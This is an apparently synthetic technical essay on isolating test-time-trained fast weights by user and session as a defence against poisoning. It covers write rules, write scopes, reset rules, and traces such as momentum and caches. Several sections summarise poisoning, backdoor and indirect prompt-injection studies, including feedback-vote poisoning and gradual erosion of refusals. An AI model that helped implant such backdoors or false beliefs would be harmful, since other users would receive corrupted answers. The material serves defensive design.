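# Isolating Fast Weights by User and Session as a Defense Against Poisoning

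## How user input gets written into weights, and what isolation means

Isolating fast weights by user and session is a security design for AI models that keep changing some of their own parameters during use. Such a model can learn a fact or habit from a conversation and retain it, and a malicious input can have a lasting effect in the same way. The design keeps each change private to the user or conversation that caused it and erases these private changes from time to time. All users share an underlying model that no conversation can alter. Few researchers have attacked such a system directly, so much of what can be said about its safety follows from the design or rests on analogy with similar systems.

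### Fixed weights and fast weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed arithmetic procedure that uses them to predict the next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights, and they usually stay fixed afterwards. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement "train then deploy". A chatbot with fixed weights may still seem to learn during a conversation because the earlier part of the conversation remains in its input.

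The software that runs these models processes many people's requests together in batches. *RW-TTT* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) points out that such batching assumes every request reads the same weights and none changes them. Because the weights are fixed, one customer cannot alter the parameters that serve another, and the software needs no extra safeguard to prevent it.

Fast weights remove that protection by design, because they are parameters that the model updates from its input while in use. Researchers call this practice test-time training. The idea predates chatbots. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) traces it to Christoph von der Malsburg's proposal to combine slow, context-independent weights with fast-changing ones. In Feng and colleagues' version, the model updates one of the three matrices in a standard network component after each chunk of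 text and leaves the other two frozen. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) worked best.

Fast weights are attractive because they can help a model handle long inputs. Feng and colleagues gave two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model the same extra training, one with fast weights and one without. On RULER, a long-context benchmark, fast weights raised accuracy from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens but did not improve it at 4,000. Their method resets the fast weights to their original values at every document boundary to stop information in one text from leaking into the next. These scores therefore measure learning within a single text, not the effects of keeping fast weights for weeks.

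### Context, saved text and fast weights

A system can keep what a user said in three places, and they differ in ways that matter once somebody has said something malicious.

The context is the text currently given to the model. A standard model stores a separate entry for each token in the context, so the store grows with the conversation. A fast-weight model instead has a matrix of fixed size and adds each new item into the same numbers. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) shows that removing the softmax from standard attention, the step that sharpens the match between a query and the stored entries, gives a model mathematically identical to a simple fast-weight model. Full attention allows precise recall, at which fast weights still do markedly worse.

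Saved text memory sits outside the model. The system stores notes about a user in a database and later adds the relevant ones to the context. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes how three products separate these notes. ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one account. Mem0, a memory service for AI agents, keeps everyone's notes in the same physical storage and relies on a filter over user identifiers to return only the right ones. Separation is also useful for reasons other than security, since a lesson one user learned from hard experience may be wrong, private or irrelevant for another (*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, 2026).

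Saved notes are easier to audit than fast weights because people can read them. An auditor who finds the line "always send invoices to this new account" can delete it and leave the rest alone. A fast-weight matrix contains no such line, only numbers that many inputs have changed, so defenses for fast weights rely heavily on controlling where a write can go.

### The write rule

The simplest useful rule for writing into fast weights is the delta rule:

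W becomes W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ

Here W is the fast-weight matrix. The key k is a column of numbers representing a cue, and the value v is what the matrix should return for that cue. The matrix currently returns Wk, so the error is v − Wk. The learning rate η (eta) sets how much of the error one write corrects. Multiplying the error by kᵀ, the key written as a row, gives a correction with the same shape as W, in the direction of the key. To read, the model multiplies the matrix by a query q to get y = Wq, which leaves W unchanged.

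Irie and Gershman note that this update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error, as in ordinary training. Subtracting Wk accounts for what the weights already store. A rule that only added vkᵀ would store double the value if given the same pair twice.

Users type text, and the frozen part of the network converts each token into a key, a value and a query. An attacker therefore has only indirect control and has to find wording that the network converts into the desired write. Other designs use a different error measure or, as *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) proposes, write into a small neural network instead of a single matrix.

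Suppose two users share W, a single row of two numbers that starts at (0, 0). User A writes the key (1, 0) with the value 5, at η = 0.5. W returns 0 for that key, so the error is 5. The update adds half the error times the key, which makes W (2.5, 0). Each time A repeats the write, the value returned for A's key moves half the remaining distance to 5, first to 3.75 and then to 4.375.

User B, who has never dealt with A, then sends a request that the network converts into the query (0.8, 0.6). If A and B share W, the answer is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 2.0, whereas before A's write it would have been 0. If B has a separate W, the answer is still 0.

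A write shifts the answer to any query q by η(v − Wk)(kᵀq), where the last factor measures how much the query overlaps with the key. The overlap is 1 for A's own key, 0.8 for B's query, and 0 for a query of (0, 1). A can therefore change B's answers without access to B's account, as long as B asks about something the network represents in a similar way. How far this carries over to real models, with thousands of dimensions and many layers, has to be tested empirically, because this small example can't show it.

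Subtracting an attacker's write from shared weights doesn't undo its effect on later writes. Suppose B notices the wrong answer and corrects it by writing the key (0.8, 0.6) with the value 0, again at η = 0.5. The shared W moves to (1.7, −0.6) and B's answer falls to 1.0. The operator then discovers A's attack and subtracts exactly what A added, (2.5, 0). That leaves (−0.8, −0.6), and B's answer is now −1.0, wrong in the other direction. B's correction would have changed nothing on a clean matrix, but it was calculated from an answer that A's write had already changed. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) describes the same problem at full scale. Once training has mixed many users' contributions into shared weights, removing one person's share is computationally infeasible without retraining.

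### Poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines poisoning as interference with a model during training, for instance by adding malicious examples to the training data. For a model with fast weights, training never quite ends, and an ordinary message can act as a training example. Poisoning here therefore means supplying input so that what the system learns from it serves the attacker. It leaves an implanted behavior in the learned state, which may be a response pattern, a false belief or a hidden trigger.

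Some implanted behaviors are silly. For example, a prankster might repeat a joke about penguins until the model ends every answer with one. An attacker could use the same mechanism to teach a coding assistant that a malicious package is the standard tool for opening spreadsheets, and the assistant would then recommend it to anyone who asks. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is worse because the model behaves normally until the input contains a particular pattern.

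### What isolation promises

Isolation by user means that the model's output for a user u must depend only on the trusted shared weights (θ), everything u's sessions have taken in so far (Hᵤ), and the current request (x). This can be written as output = F(θ, Hᵤ, x). Most models pick their words partly at random, so strictly the condition applies to the probabilities of the possible answers. For isolation by session, Hᵤ contains only the current session's inputs.

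An equivalent test is to erase everything the other users ever did and rerun u's requests, which should give u the same results. Computer security has long called this property noninterference, and lecture slides from Purdue University define it this way, by removing one group's commands and comparing what the other group observes. In the example above, erasing A's write changes B's answer from 2.0 to 0 when they share W, so the shared design fails the test.

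Noninterference rules out leaks between users as well as poisoning. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant that stores user A's grocery budget and later mentions it to user B. No one attacked the assistant, but A's input still affected B's answer.

Several groups have built systems with this property, and they mostly argue that it follows from the system's structure. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives each user of an agent system a separate context, memory and record of information flows, and derives noninterference from that separation. For fast weights, Yang and colleagues require every changeable state to have exactly one owner and let a write alter only that owner's copy. This rule has to be explicit because careless batching can corrupt one request's state with another's.

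Schneider and colleagues come closest to measuring isolation between users. Their system keeps everything user-specific in a private file that never enters the shared weights, and they tested whether one user's file affected another user's answers. Their contamination score, which measures similarity between users beyond what the shared model explains, was 0.009 for one small model and 0.049 for another. These scores are low, but the test used four invented users, each with a different specialty, which the researchers call the easiest possible configuration. It also included no attacks, so the case for their design still rests mainly on its structure.

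The word "trusted" in the definition matters because if a provider later trains the shared weights θ on customers' conversations, other people's inputs come back in through θ, even if the private parts stay separate. Tying memories to accounts does not prevent this. According to *Isolated but Exposed*, OpenAI prevents it for Team and Enterprise workspaces with a separate measure, excluding their conversations from training.

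The definition of isolation also sets no standard for what gets written, so a private matrix can store a falsehood as easily as a fact. Isolation limits who a bad write can harm, but detecting bad writes requires other defenses.

### Three attackers and three tools

How much that limit helps depends on who is attacking. In the simplest case, the attacker is another user who writes from one account to try to change the answers that other accounts receive. Isolation is meant to stop this, and if it works, the attacker corrupts only their own copy of the fast weights.

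An attacker without an account can plant text in a document or web page and wait for the victim's model to read it. Vassilev and colleagues call the general technique indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker controls a resource that the model consumes and never touches the prompt. Isolation treats a page that the victim's model has read as the victim's own input, so the poison gets inside the boundary even when the boundary works as intended. Another user can attack a colleague the same way by sharing a file that contains poisoned text.

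The last attacker is the user themselves, who wants to wear down the model's refusals and get help with something it should not help with. Vassilev and colleagues list a similar attack, fine-tuning a model to remove its safety behavior. Private fast weights could let anyone who can hold a conversation do this more slowly. Isolation may even help this attacker, since it keeps other users' writes from interfering. The people harmed may not use the system at all.

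Builders have three main tools for limiting which requests a write can affect. Session-scoped memory gives each conversation its own fast weights, which start from a trusted state and are discarded when the conversation ends. Scheduled resets restore learned weights to a trusted earlier version at set times, even if no one suspects an attack. Per-user adapters let learning last across sessions by storing it in a small, private set of added parameters that the system applies only to one user's requests.

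The usual kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The model then computes with W + BA, and training changes only B and A. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-4 LoRA adapter for it (B has four columns and A four rows) holds 32,768, or one for every 512. Schneider and colleagues store a rank-4 adapter and two other small components in each user's personal files, which take up 2 to 5 megabytes. They accept that an adapter this small can capture only part of a person's preferences. A small change can still do harm, as user A's rank-one write did in the two-user example.

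## Choosing how far each write may reach

The builder must first decide each write's scope, meaning the set of future requests it can affect. With saved notes this choice can wait, because an administrator can later copy a note from one employee's memory into the whole company's. An administrator can't copy a single change out of a weight matrix that several people have changed, so the builder must decide which copy of the weights a request may change before that request arrives.

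A request can read from more weights than it writes to. It might use the shared weights, a company's adapter and the user's own fast weights, but change only the user's fast weights. Users then benefit from what others have taught the model without being able to alter the weights that store it.

### The five scopes

| Scope | What the system can learn | Whom a bad write can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The text or image at hand | The sender of that request, once |
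| Session | The current task, with its files, names and corrections | The people in that conversation, until it closes |
| User | Habits, preferences and recurring work | That user, until a reset |
| Organization | House style, internal systems, common procedures | Every member, including those who never saw the poisoned text |
| Everyone | Anything that many users run into | Every user |

Request scope is the safest option and usually the least effective. The evidence comes from test-time adaptation, in which an image classifier adjusts itself to the unlabeled pictures it receives, for example to cope with fog that was absent from its training data. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) note in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that methods which adapt to one image at a time avoid the risk of one user affecting another, but usually perform worse than methods that adapt to a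 batch. Cong, He and colleagues (2023) note in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* that one method does much better when it carries its changes forward than when it goes back to the original weights for every image. A language model might lose less performance under request scope, since one request can contain an entire book, and Feng and colleagues' fast weights already helped within a single long text.

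With session scope, a correction in the third message still holds in the fortieth. A poisoned file that the user opens early can also affect everything after it, but the damage ends with the session. This protection is lost if the session stays open too long. An agent that watches a company's inbox may run for months and collect as many writes in one session as a permanent store would. Builders of such agents need a rule for closing sessions, such as closing one after each completed task.

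User scope keeps what the model learned on Monday for use on Friday, including anything it learned from poisoned input. The poisoning can also harm people other than the user, such as the clients of an accountant whose private copy has learned a false tax rule.

Organization scope saves employees from repeating the same explanations. Once one employee has told the model that "Atlas" is the old billing database, their 5,000 colleagues don't have to. But if one employee opens a poisoned web page, it can change the answers that everyone receives, so an attacker needs to fool only the least careful employee.

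Only writes shared with every user let everyone benefit from what the model learns from a few. When a popular software library changes, for example, the first hundred programmers to hit the resulting error could teach the model the fix for everybody else. An attacker would use the same channel to poison the model.

### When the owner is several people

Yang and colleagues' rule that every changeable state has exactly one owner sounds simple until somebody has to name the owner.

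Shared accounts are the most common problem. A family may use one subscription, and a hospital ward may leave one login open all day. Because the system identifies users only by account, isolating accounts doesn't protect people who share one from each other. If a teenager trains the family's copy to end every answer with a penguin joke, the parents' answers will end with one too. Separate profiles help if people switch between them. Where they won't, session scope is the safer default, because it doesn't depend on knowing who is typing.

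In a company workspace, both the employee and the employer have some claim to be the owner. If the company gives all its staff one adapter that anyone's conversations can change, a contractor hired for two weeks can affect the answers the finance department gets a year later. If every employee has a private copy instead, then when an employee leaves, the company loses what that person taught the model.

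A reasonable compromise is to keep ordinary writes at user scope and make promotion to the whole organization a separate step. One person collects useful examples as text, a second person reviews them, and the company trains its adapter on the approved set. This stops a single conversation from changing the company's adapter by itself. Reviewers will still miss some bad examples, and I know of no experiment that measures how often.

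When an agent serves many people through one account, isolating weights by account does not protect those people from each other. For example, an airline that runs a support chatbot on a provider's model is a single customer with one account. If "per user" means per account, every passenger writes into the same weights, and one of them could gradually teach the chatbot that canceled flights always earn double refunds. The provider's documentation might truthfully describe the system as isolated by customer, even though the passengers share it. The weights should belong to the person on whose behalf the request runs, or to the session if that person is anonymous, and the airline's software has to pass that identity along with each request.

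When six colleagues talk to one assistant in a group chat, the only sensible choice is to tie what the assistant learns there to the conversation rather than to any one participant. The system should also avoid loading any participant's private weights into the chat, since the answers could reveal to the others what the model had learned from that person.

### What happened when image classifiers shared a stream

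The longest line of experiments on shared writes concerns image classifiers, where one model serves many people and keeps adjusting to whatever they submit. The first attacks on such models date from 2023.

Wu and colleagues' Distribution Invading Attack targeted classifiers that processed 200 images at a time and used batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal signals by their average and spread across the batch. An adapting model recomputes those figures from the incoming images, so one strange image changes how the network handles the other 199. The main attack exploited only this rescaling. Most of the methods they tested also update the weights with a training step on the batch, but that did little to weaken the attack.

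The attacker submitted 10 malicious images per batch, a 5% share, and tried to make the model assign a chosen wrong label to one specific image from someone else, without altering that image. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded photographs, the attack worked in at least 92.8% of trials against each of the six adaptation methods. On CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of much smaller pictures, it worked only about a quarter of the time with a 5% share, and the attacker needed a 20% share to succeed in more than 80% of trials.

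Wu and colleagues also tried to cause general damage. With a 20% share, error on other people's images rose from about 11% to 28% on CIFAR-10-C. With a 10% share on ImageNet-C, it rose from 43–48% to 70–79%, depending on the method.

However, this attacker knew the model's weights at the moment of the attack and could read the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might.

Cong and colleagues gave their attacker much less access. In TePA, their test-time poisoning attack, the attacker can only submit images. The attacker knows which adaptation method the operator uses but can't see the model's weights or outputs, and so prepares most of the poisoned images on a substitute model. In the most extreme case, 10 poisoned images cut accuracy on clean test images from 76.20% to 41.83%. The attacker doesn't need a substitute model against the adaptation method used in that case, because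 ordinary images with random noise added are enough.

Poisoned inputs did less harm when they were mixed with legitimate ones. When each input had a 20% chance of being poisoned, accuracy under a method called TENT fell by 2.9 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the kind of test image. With a 50% chance, accuracy under another method fell from 93.4% to 88.5% on undamaged images.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that both studies had overstated the risk. Customers of a cloud service can't normally read each other's inputs or watch the weights change. They also can't normally deliver all their poisoned inputs before anyone else arrives, as the attacker did in Cong and colleagues' main tests. Su and colleagues' attacker knows the original published model, sees only their own inputs and the answers to them, and has to act while honest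 users are sending images too. The test still favored the attacker in one way, because by default they supplied half of all inputs.

The older attacks were much weaker under these rules. TENT, which trains a model to be more confident in its predictions, had an error rate of 19.7% on other users' CIFAR-10-C images when nobody attacked. Adapted versions of Wu and colleagues' attack and TePA raised that to 26.0% and 33.8%, respectively, while Su and colleagues' strongest attack raised it to 73.9%. A model that never adapted had an error rate of 43.8%, so adaptation more than halved the error without an attack but made it much higher under the strongest one.

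Poisoning did little damage to CoTTA and ROID, more careful methods that limit how fast or how far the model drifts from its original weights. Their error rose from about 16% to no more than 19% when the poison arrived at regular intervals, and slightly more when it came in concentrated bursts. Su and colleagues then added protections to the simple method one at a time. Three of them together cut its error from 73.9% to 19.8%: ignoring inputs that the model was unsure about, training it to give consistent answers on altered copies of each image, and averaging updates over time. Randomly restoring some of the original weights brought no further improvement.

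I think Su and colleagues are right about the earlier studies, and their results show that a shared stream can be quite robust. But they measured average error, which a selective attack need not raise much. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) built such an attack in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*. It makes the model misread only images that carry a particular mark, such as a patch stuck on a physical object, while the mix of labels for all other images stays close to normal. This matters because an operator without correct answers to compare with can only watch for odd patterns in the output. The attacker couldn't see other users' images and didn't know which adaptation method was running, yet about 90% of the marked images received the attacker's label. The attack works when the attacker's and victim's images are in the same batch, which a system with separate state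 for each user would never allow.

These results only partly apply to language models. Language models normally rescale each token's signals separately, so the route through batch normalization mostly disappears. The route through the weights remains in principle, but the size of its effect can't be inferred from these numbers.

### One user's votes

Some chatbot providers already pool users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on answers and later use them to train the model that everyone shares. The weights change in occasional training runs instead of during the conversation, but the writes still reach every user.

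*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what a single ordinary user could do through this channel. The user controls the prompts and the votes but can't write the answers, so the model has to produce a false statement before the user can reward it. The user therefore sends requests that leave the model about equally likely to give a true or a false answer, and upvotes the false one. The even odds matter because rewarding an answer the model was certain to give teaches it almost nothing.

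The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter open model and 2,000 training examples, 10% of which came from the attacker. The researchers then asked the model multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, without the attacker's prompts. The model chose the false claim 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had also included the target question in the poisoned prompts. The model's score on a small general-knowledge test stayed about the same, so a routine quality check would probably have missed the change.

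The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its ordinary answers about invented animals and financial news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time, but an attacker who can supply half of a provider's feedback probably has better options.

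Insecure code was the exception. With the usual 10% of 2,000 examples, the model wrote code that skipped a website's security check in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to teach it a new fact. If so, the penguin jokes and the malicious spreadsheet package may need quite different amounts of poison.

The training method also seems to matter. The main results used KTO, which learns from single votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the reported rates were only 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended ones. The paper calls these effects comparable to the KTO results, which seems too generous. The experiments also left out whatever filters commercial providers apply to votes, but they do show that an attacker needs no special access to put a false preference into pooled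 weights.

### Does a large pool dilute poison?

One argument for pooling is that the honest majority should outweigh an attacker, since one attacker among a million honest users supplies about a millionth of the data.

Hillel and colleagues varied the amounts of clean and poisoned feedback in their experiments on false financial news. With no poisoned feedback, the model picked the false headline 34% of the time, since small models tend to guess about such things. With 100 poisoned examples, it picked the false headline 73% of the time, even though the feedback also included 10,000 clean examples.

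In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested dilution on a far larger scale. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

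Fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant, gave similar results and is closer to what a pooled adapter would go through. On GPT-3.5-turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a backdoor to work more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to their fine-tuning results in which the required number grows very slowly, roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. Under that relationship, squaring the dataset, say from 1,000 examples to a million, adds only a fixed number to the poisoned examples an attacker needs. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the finding that the required number barely grows is more reliable than the exact formula.

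The delta rule suggests why dilution might fail, since a write affects only queries that overlap with its key. Honest users who ask about recipes or tax law mostly write keys that overlap little with the attacker's, so their writes don't correct the attacker's association. In a small matrix, enough of these writes would eventually blur that association, but they would also blur everyone's useful ones. Hillel and colleagues hypothesize that something similar explains their own results, with the poisoned examples all pushing the model in one direction while the clean ones push in unrelated directions.

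Clean data helps more when it contradicts the poison or arrives after it. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, then trained it to answer German questions in English. About 100 of these corrective examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In a separate test that put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, ordinary clean data had almost eliminated the backdoor by the end of 100,000 examples. Order also mattered in one of Cong and colleagues' image classifiers, where accuracy was 66.2% when 500 clean images followed 500 poisoned ones and 44.4% when the clean images came first. In a live system the attacker can keep writing, so honest users' data won't reliably come after the poison.

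With a lower learning rate, an attacker also needs more poisoned examples. On GPT-3.5-turbo, cutting the rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The model would presumably learn useful lessons more slowly as well.

If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, a pool becomes less safe as it grows. For example, if one user in 100,000 is malicious, a service with a million users has 10 attackers, and one with 100 million has 1,000. The larger group can supply a hundred times as much poison, even though its share of users is the same. If count matters more than share, other users' clean data also apparently offers little protection, which weakens the objection that a private copy loses that protection.

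Souly and colleagues tested only narrow backdoors, and a more complicated behavior might need more poison. Both studies trained one model on a mixture of examples, so they don't show what happens when a provider averages adapters that users trained separately, as in federated learning, which has its own poisoning attacks. For a pool trained directly on users' inputs, I would not count dilution as a defense.

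### How many people one success reaches

A simple calculation shows how much scope matters. Suppose a service has one million users and attackers make 100 independent attempts to poison it, each with a 1% chance of success. These are invented numbers. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If all users share the same weights and any successful attempt exposes all of them, the expected number of exposed users is 0.634 × 1,000,000, or about 634,000. If each user has a private copy and each attempt targets a different user, the expected number is 100 × 0.01, or 1.

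The chance that at least one attack succeeds is 63% with or without isolation, but isolation limits how many people are exposed. In the shared system, a single success exposes everyone, while in the isolated system the chance that five or more people are exposed is about 0.3%. If attackers can write only from their own accounts, any poisoned copy in the isolated system belongs to an attacker.

Organization scope falls in between. If the million users work for 1,000 companies of 1,000 employees each, and each attempt targets a different company, the attackers can expect to poison one company and expose its 1,000 employees.

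The comparison holds even if the assumptions change a lot. Private copies might be easier to poison, but even if all 100 attempts against them succeeded, only 100 people would be exposed. For the shared system to have just one expected victim, the chance of success per attempt would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 100 million. Dilution would have to be extraordinarily effective to lower it that far, and the measurements so far suggest that it isn't.

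The assumption that any successful attempt reaches everyone favors isolation the most. Everyone in the shared system would run on altered weights, but a backdoor affects only people whose input contains the trigger, and a lie about an obscure animal affects only people who ask about it. The figure of 634,000 therefore counts people exposed to the poison, and the number harmed could be far smaller. The figure of one also depends on there being only 100 attempts. If 100,000 users' models read a poisoned web page, that makes 100,000 attempts, and at 1% each the page would poison about 1,000 private copies even if isolation held.

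## Keeping writes inside one session

Most researchers who design fast weights already give each text a clean memory, so the session is the easiest scope to build. The serving software is harder because it has to run many sessions at once on one machine while keeping each session's writes out of the others.

### The life of a session memory

Every session begins with a copy of the same learned starting state, W₀. In the test-time training (TTT) layer described in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), all sequences share W₀, and every later state belongs to a single sequence.

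The model then alternates between reading from the fast weights and writing to them. In Feng and colleagues' In-Place Test-Time Training (In-Place TTT), the model processes each chunk of text with the current fast weights, then updates them from that chunk. Suppose chunks are 512 tokens long and a user pastes in a 1,300-token contract. The model processes the first 512 tokens with the starting weights, W₀, and uses those tokens to update W₀ to W₁. It processes the next 512 with W₁ and updates to W₂. It processes the last 276 with W₂ and holds them in a buffer until 236 more tokens arrive to complete the chunk. When the user closes the session, the software deletes W₂ and the buffer, and the next session starts from W₀.

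Some designs, such as the TTT layers described in an NVIDIA explainer, update first and then read from the new weights. Feng and colleagues' design reads first, so a malicious sentence can't affect the output through the fast weights until the next chunk. It can still have an immediate effect through attention, the part of the network that draws on earlier text.

Their update rule also differs from the delta rule:

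W becomes W + ηV̂ᵀZ

Z holds the network's internal signals for the chunk, which serve as keys. V̂ holds targets built from the tokens that come next, so the memory learns which tokens tend to follow which. Because the update rule only adds, an attacker who repeats a sentence in chunk after chunk can push the weights further each time.

How much a model gains from updating its fast weights during use depends heavily on their starting state, W₀. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, train W₀ by rehearsal. Their method, TTT-E2E, lets the model update its fast weights while it works through a training text, then adjusts W₀ to improve the predictions the model made along the way. In a small test on a network without attention, updates during use helped only slightly when W₀ came from ordinary training. With a rehearsed W₀, the same network did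 almost as well as one with full attention.

Discarding a session's memory returns the fast weights to W₀, the state from which the model has learned to start, so it is less drastic than it sounds. But W₀ is part of the shared weights, and anyone who can alter it can affect every future session. The serving software should therefore have no permission to write to it.

### What changes and what stays frozen

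Four designs show the range of choices. Several of them update an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a standard network component that processes each token separately.

| Design | What changes during a session | What stays frozen | When the memory starts over |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT layers | A small model inside each layer, either one matrix or a two-layer MLP | The projections that make keys, values and queries, and the rest of the network | At each new sequence, by construction |
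| Titans | A small neural memory, with its momentum | Attention weights, projections and a set of task parameters | The method defines a starting state but no rule for returning to it |
| In-Place TTT | The last of three matrices in the MLPs chosen for updating | The other two matrices and the rest of the network | At every document boundary |
| TTT-E2E | One MLP in each of the last quarter of the network's blocks | Everything else, including a second MLP in those same blocks | Between training documents, with the serving rule left to the deployer |

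In-Place TTT requires particular care because its fast weights are part of the original model. If the server holds only one copy of those weights and updates it in place, every session will run on the updated weights. The builder has to either give each session its own copy or store only the session's accumulated change and add it to the shared weights when that session runs. The second option works with Feng and colleagues' rule because the current weights always equal W₀ plus a sum of updates. *Select-TTT* (2026), a follow-up that makes the updates more selective, keeps the same division between frozen and fast matrices, so it needs the same precaution.

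In TTT-E2E, the second, frozen MLP is meant to protect what the model learned in training. Tandon and colleagues call it "safe" storage, meaning safe from forgetting. The updated MLP still contributes to every answer, so a poisoned write can change the output even though the frozen MLP stays intact.

Letting less of the model change might limit the damage, but it can also make the model worse at using longer texts. In a 24-layer model with 760 million parameters, Tandon and colleagues found that updating six layers was enough to make good use of longer texts, but updating one or three was not. Those six layers give each session 88 million changeable numbers. At two bytes each, they take up about 176 megabytes per session, or 176 gigabytes for a thousand open sessions.

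Titans has a forgetting mechanism that is easy to mistake for a reset. Behrouz and colleagues update the memory M in two steps, which can be written as

S becomes μS − θ∇ℓ

M becomes (1 − α)M + S

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the memory's error, θ is the learning rate, and S is the momentum, a running record of recent updates. The fraction μ sets how much of that record carries over, and α sets how much of the old memory to forget. Behrouz and colleagues note that α close to 1 can clear the entire memory.

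However, the model calculates α from the input, so an attacker's text can influence whether the memory forgets. Even with α = 1, M becomes S, which still contains earlier writes unless μ is also 0. Forgetting also shrinks the memory toward zero instead of returning it to its learned starting state. The serving software therefore has to reset the memory, using a rule that no user's text can change.

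The design of such a memory determines how much of an attacker's text it can hold. When Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of text, a model with full attention found it 99% of the time. TTT-E2E found it only 6% of the time, because its fast weights keep general patterns and lose exact details. An attacker could presumably plant a tendency there more easily than an exact detail such as a bank account number.

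In *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, Zhao and Jones (2026) built a memory that is much better at recalling exact details. It has 262,144 slots, and each token uses only eight. After one pass through a text, some of their models retrieved a hidden six-digit number less than 10% of the time. A second pass often raised that to more than 50%, and further passes to more than 70%. In a design like this, repeating a planted instruction within a session could make it much easier to retrieve.

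### Which designs specify a reset

Feng and colleagues give the most explicit rule, which is to reset the fast weights at document boundaries. Sun and colleagues' sample code creates a new learner each time the layer receives a sequence, so it resets with every sequence. The pseudocode in *Test-Time Training Done Right* (2025) gives the fast weights a batch dimension, so each sequence in a batch has its own set.

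Tandon and colleagues treat resets between training documents as normal but try to avoid needing them. They discarded documents shorter than 8,000 tokens because packing several into one sequence would have required resets, which slowed training on their hardware. They also note that people don't constantly reset their minds, and cite a robot-control study in which learning without resets brought a much larger improvement. Anyone deploying their model therefore has to decide where a session ends, and has some reason to prolong it.

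A builder can't assume that fast weights are separate by default. Zhao and Jones's memory keeps one set for all the sequences in a batch, whereas TTT layers, they note, keep one per sequence. When several tokens update the same slot, the method averages their updates. If an operator served a batch of different customers this way, one customer's text would change the memory used to answer another. Zhao and Jones were studying how well the memory works, and they measured prediction on one sequence at a time, deliberately without resets between segments. Their design might be fine for a single user, but a shared service would have to give each session its own set of fast weights.

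Even the clearest of these rules refers to sequences or documents. In training, a sequence is one unbroken string of tokens, but a chat session consists of several requests, possibly with a long break between them, and the server may move the user's state off the graphics processor (GPU) during the break. Resetting after every request would erase what the model had learned during the session, while a rule that resets only when the user signals the end of the session might never trigger. The deployer has to assign each request to a session, restore that session's state when the user returns, and close the session after a set period of inactivity.

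### Everything that carries a write

Clearing the fast weights alone doesn't return the system to a clean state, because a write leaves traces elsewhere.

Momentum is the easiest to overlook. Sun and colleagues count any optimizer state, the records that an update rule keeps between steps, as part of a TTT layer's memory. Suppose an attacker's last update raised one weight by 0.1, with μ = 0.9 and no forgetting. The server then restores the weights for the next session but not the momentum. Even if the new session's text contributes no gradient, the next updates add 0.09, then 0.081, and so on, for a total of 0.9, nine times the attacker's last update. In Titans μ varies with the input, so the total would vary too.

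Buffered tokens will change the weights at the next write. In the contract example, 276 tokens were still in the buffer when the user closed the session. If the next session inherited that buffer, more than half of the text used for its first write would come from another user. The buffer can also contain text the model generated. TTT-E2E trains on its own output once there is enough to fill a batch, so a poisoned answer can be used in another write. Zhao and Jones's memory likewise stores pairs of predicted and target values until it has a full chunk.

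The attention cache stores keys and values for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. It holds a representation of the malicious text, and in layers above the fast weights it also reflects what those weights had learned. If the software resets the weights but keeps the cache, the malicious text can still affect the model's output.

Reusing the cache across requests creates another problem. Many services start every conversation with the same instructions, and a server with fixed weights can process that text once and share the result. With fast weights, sharing the result is safe only if every session would have processed the text from the same W₀. Anything cached after a session's first private write can't safely be shared with other sessions, even if another user later sends the same text.

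Checkpoints include the copies a server makes before a risky update and the state it stores while a user is away. Restoring an old checkpoint can bring back poison that a reset removed. Each checkpoint needs a label naming its owner and session, and the server has to delete it when the session closes.

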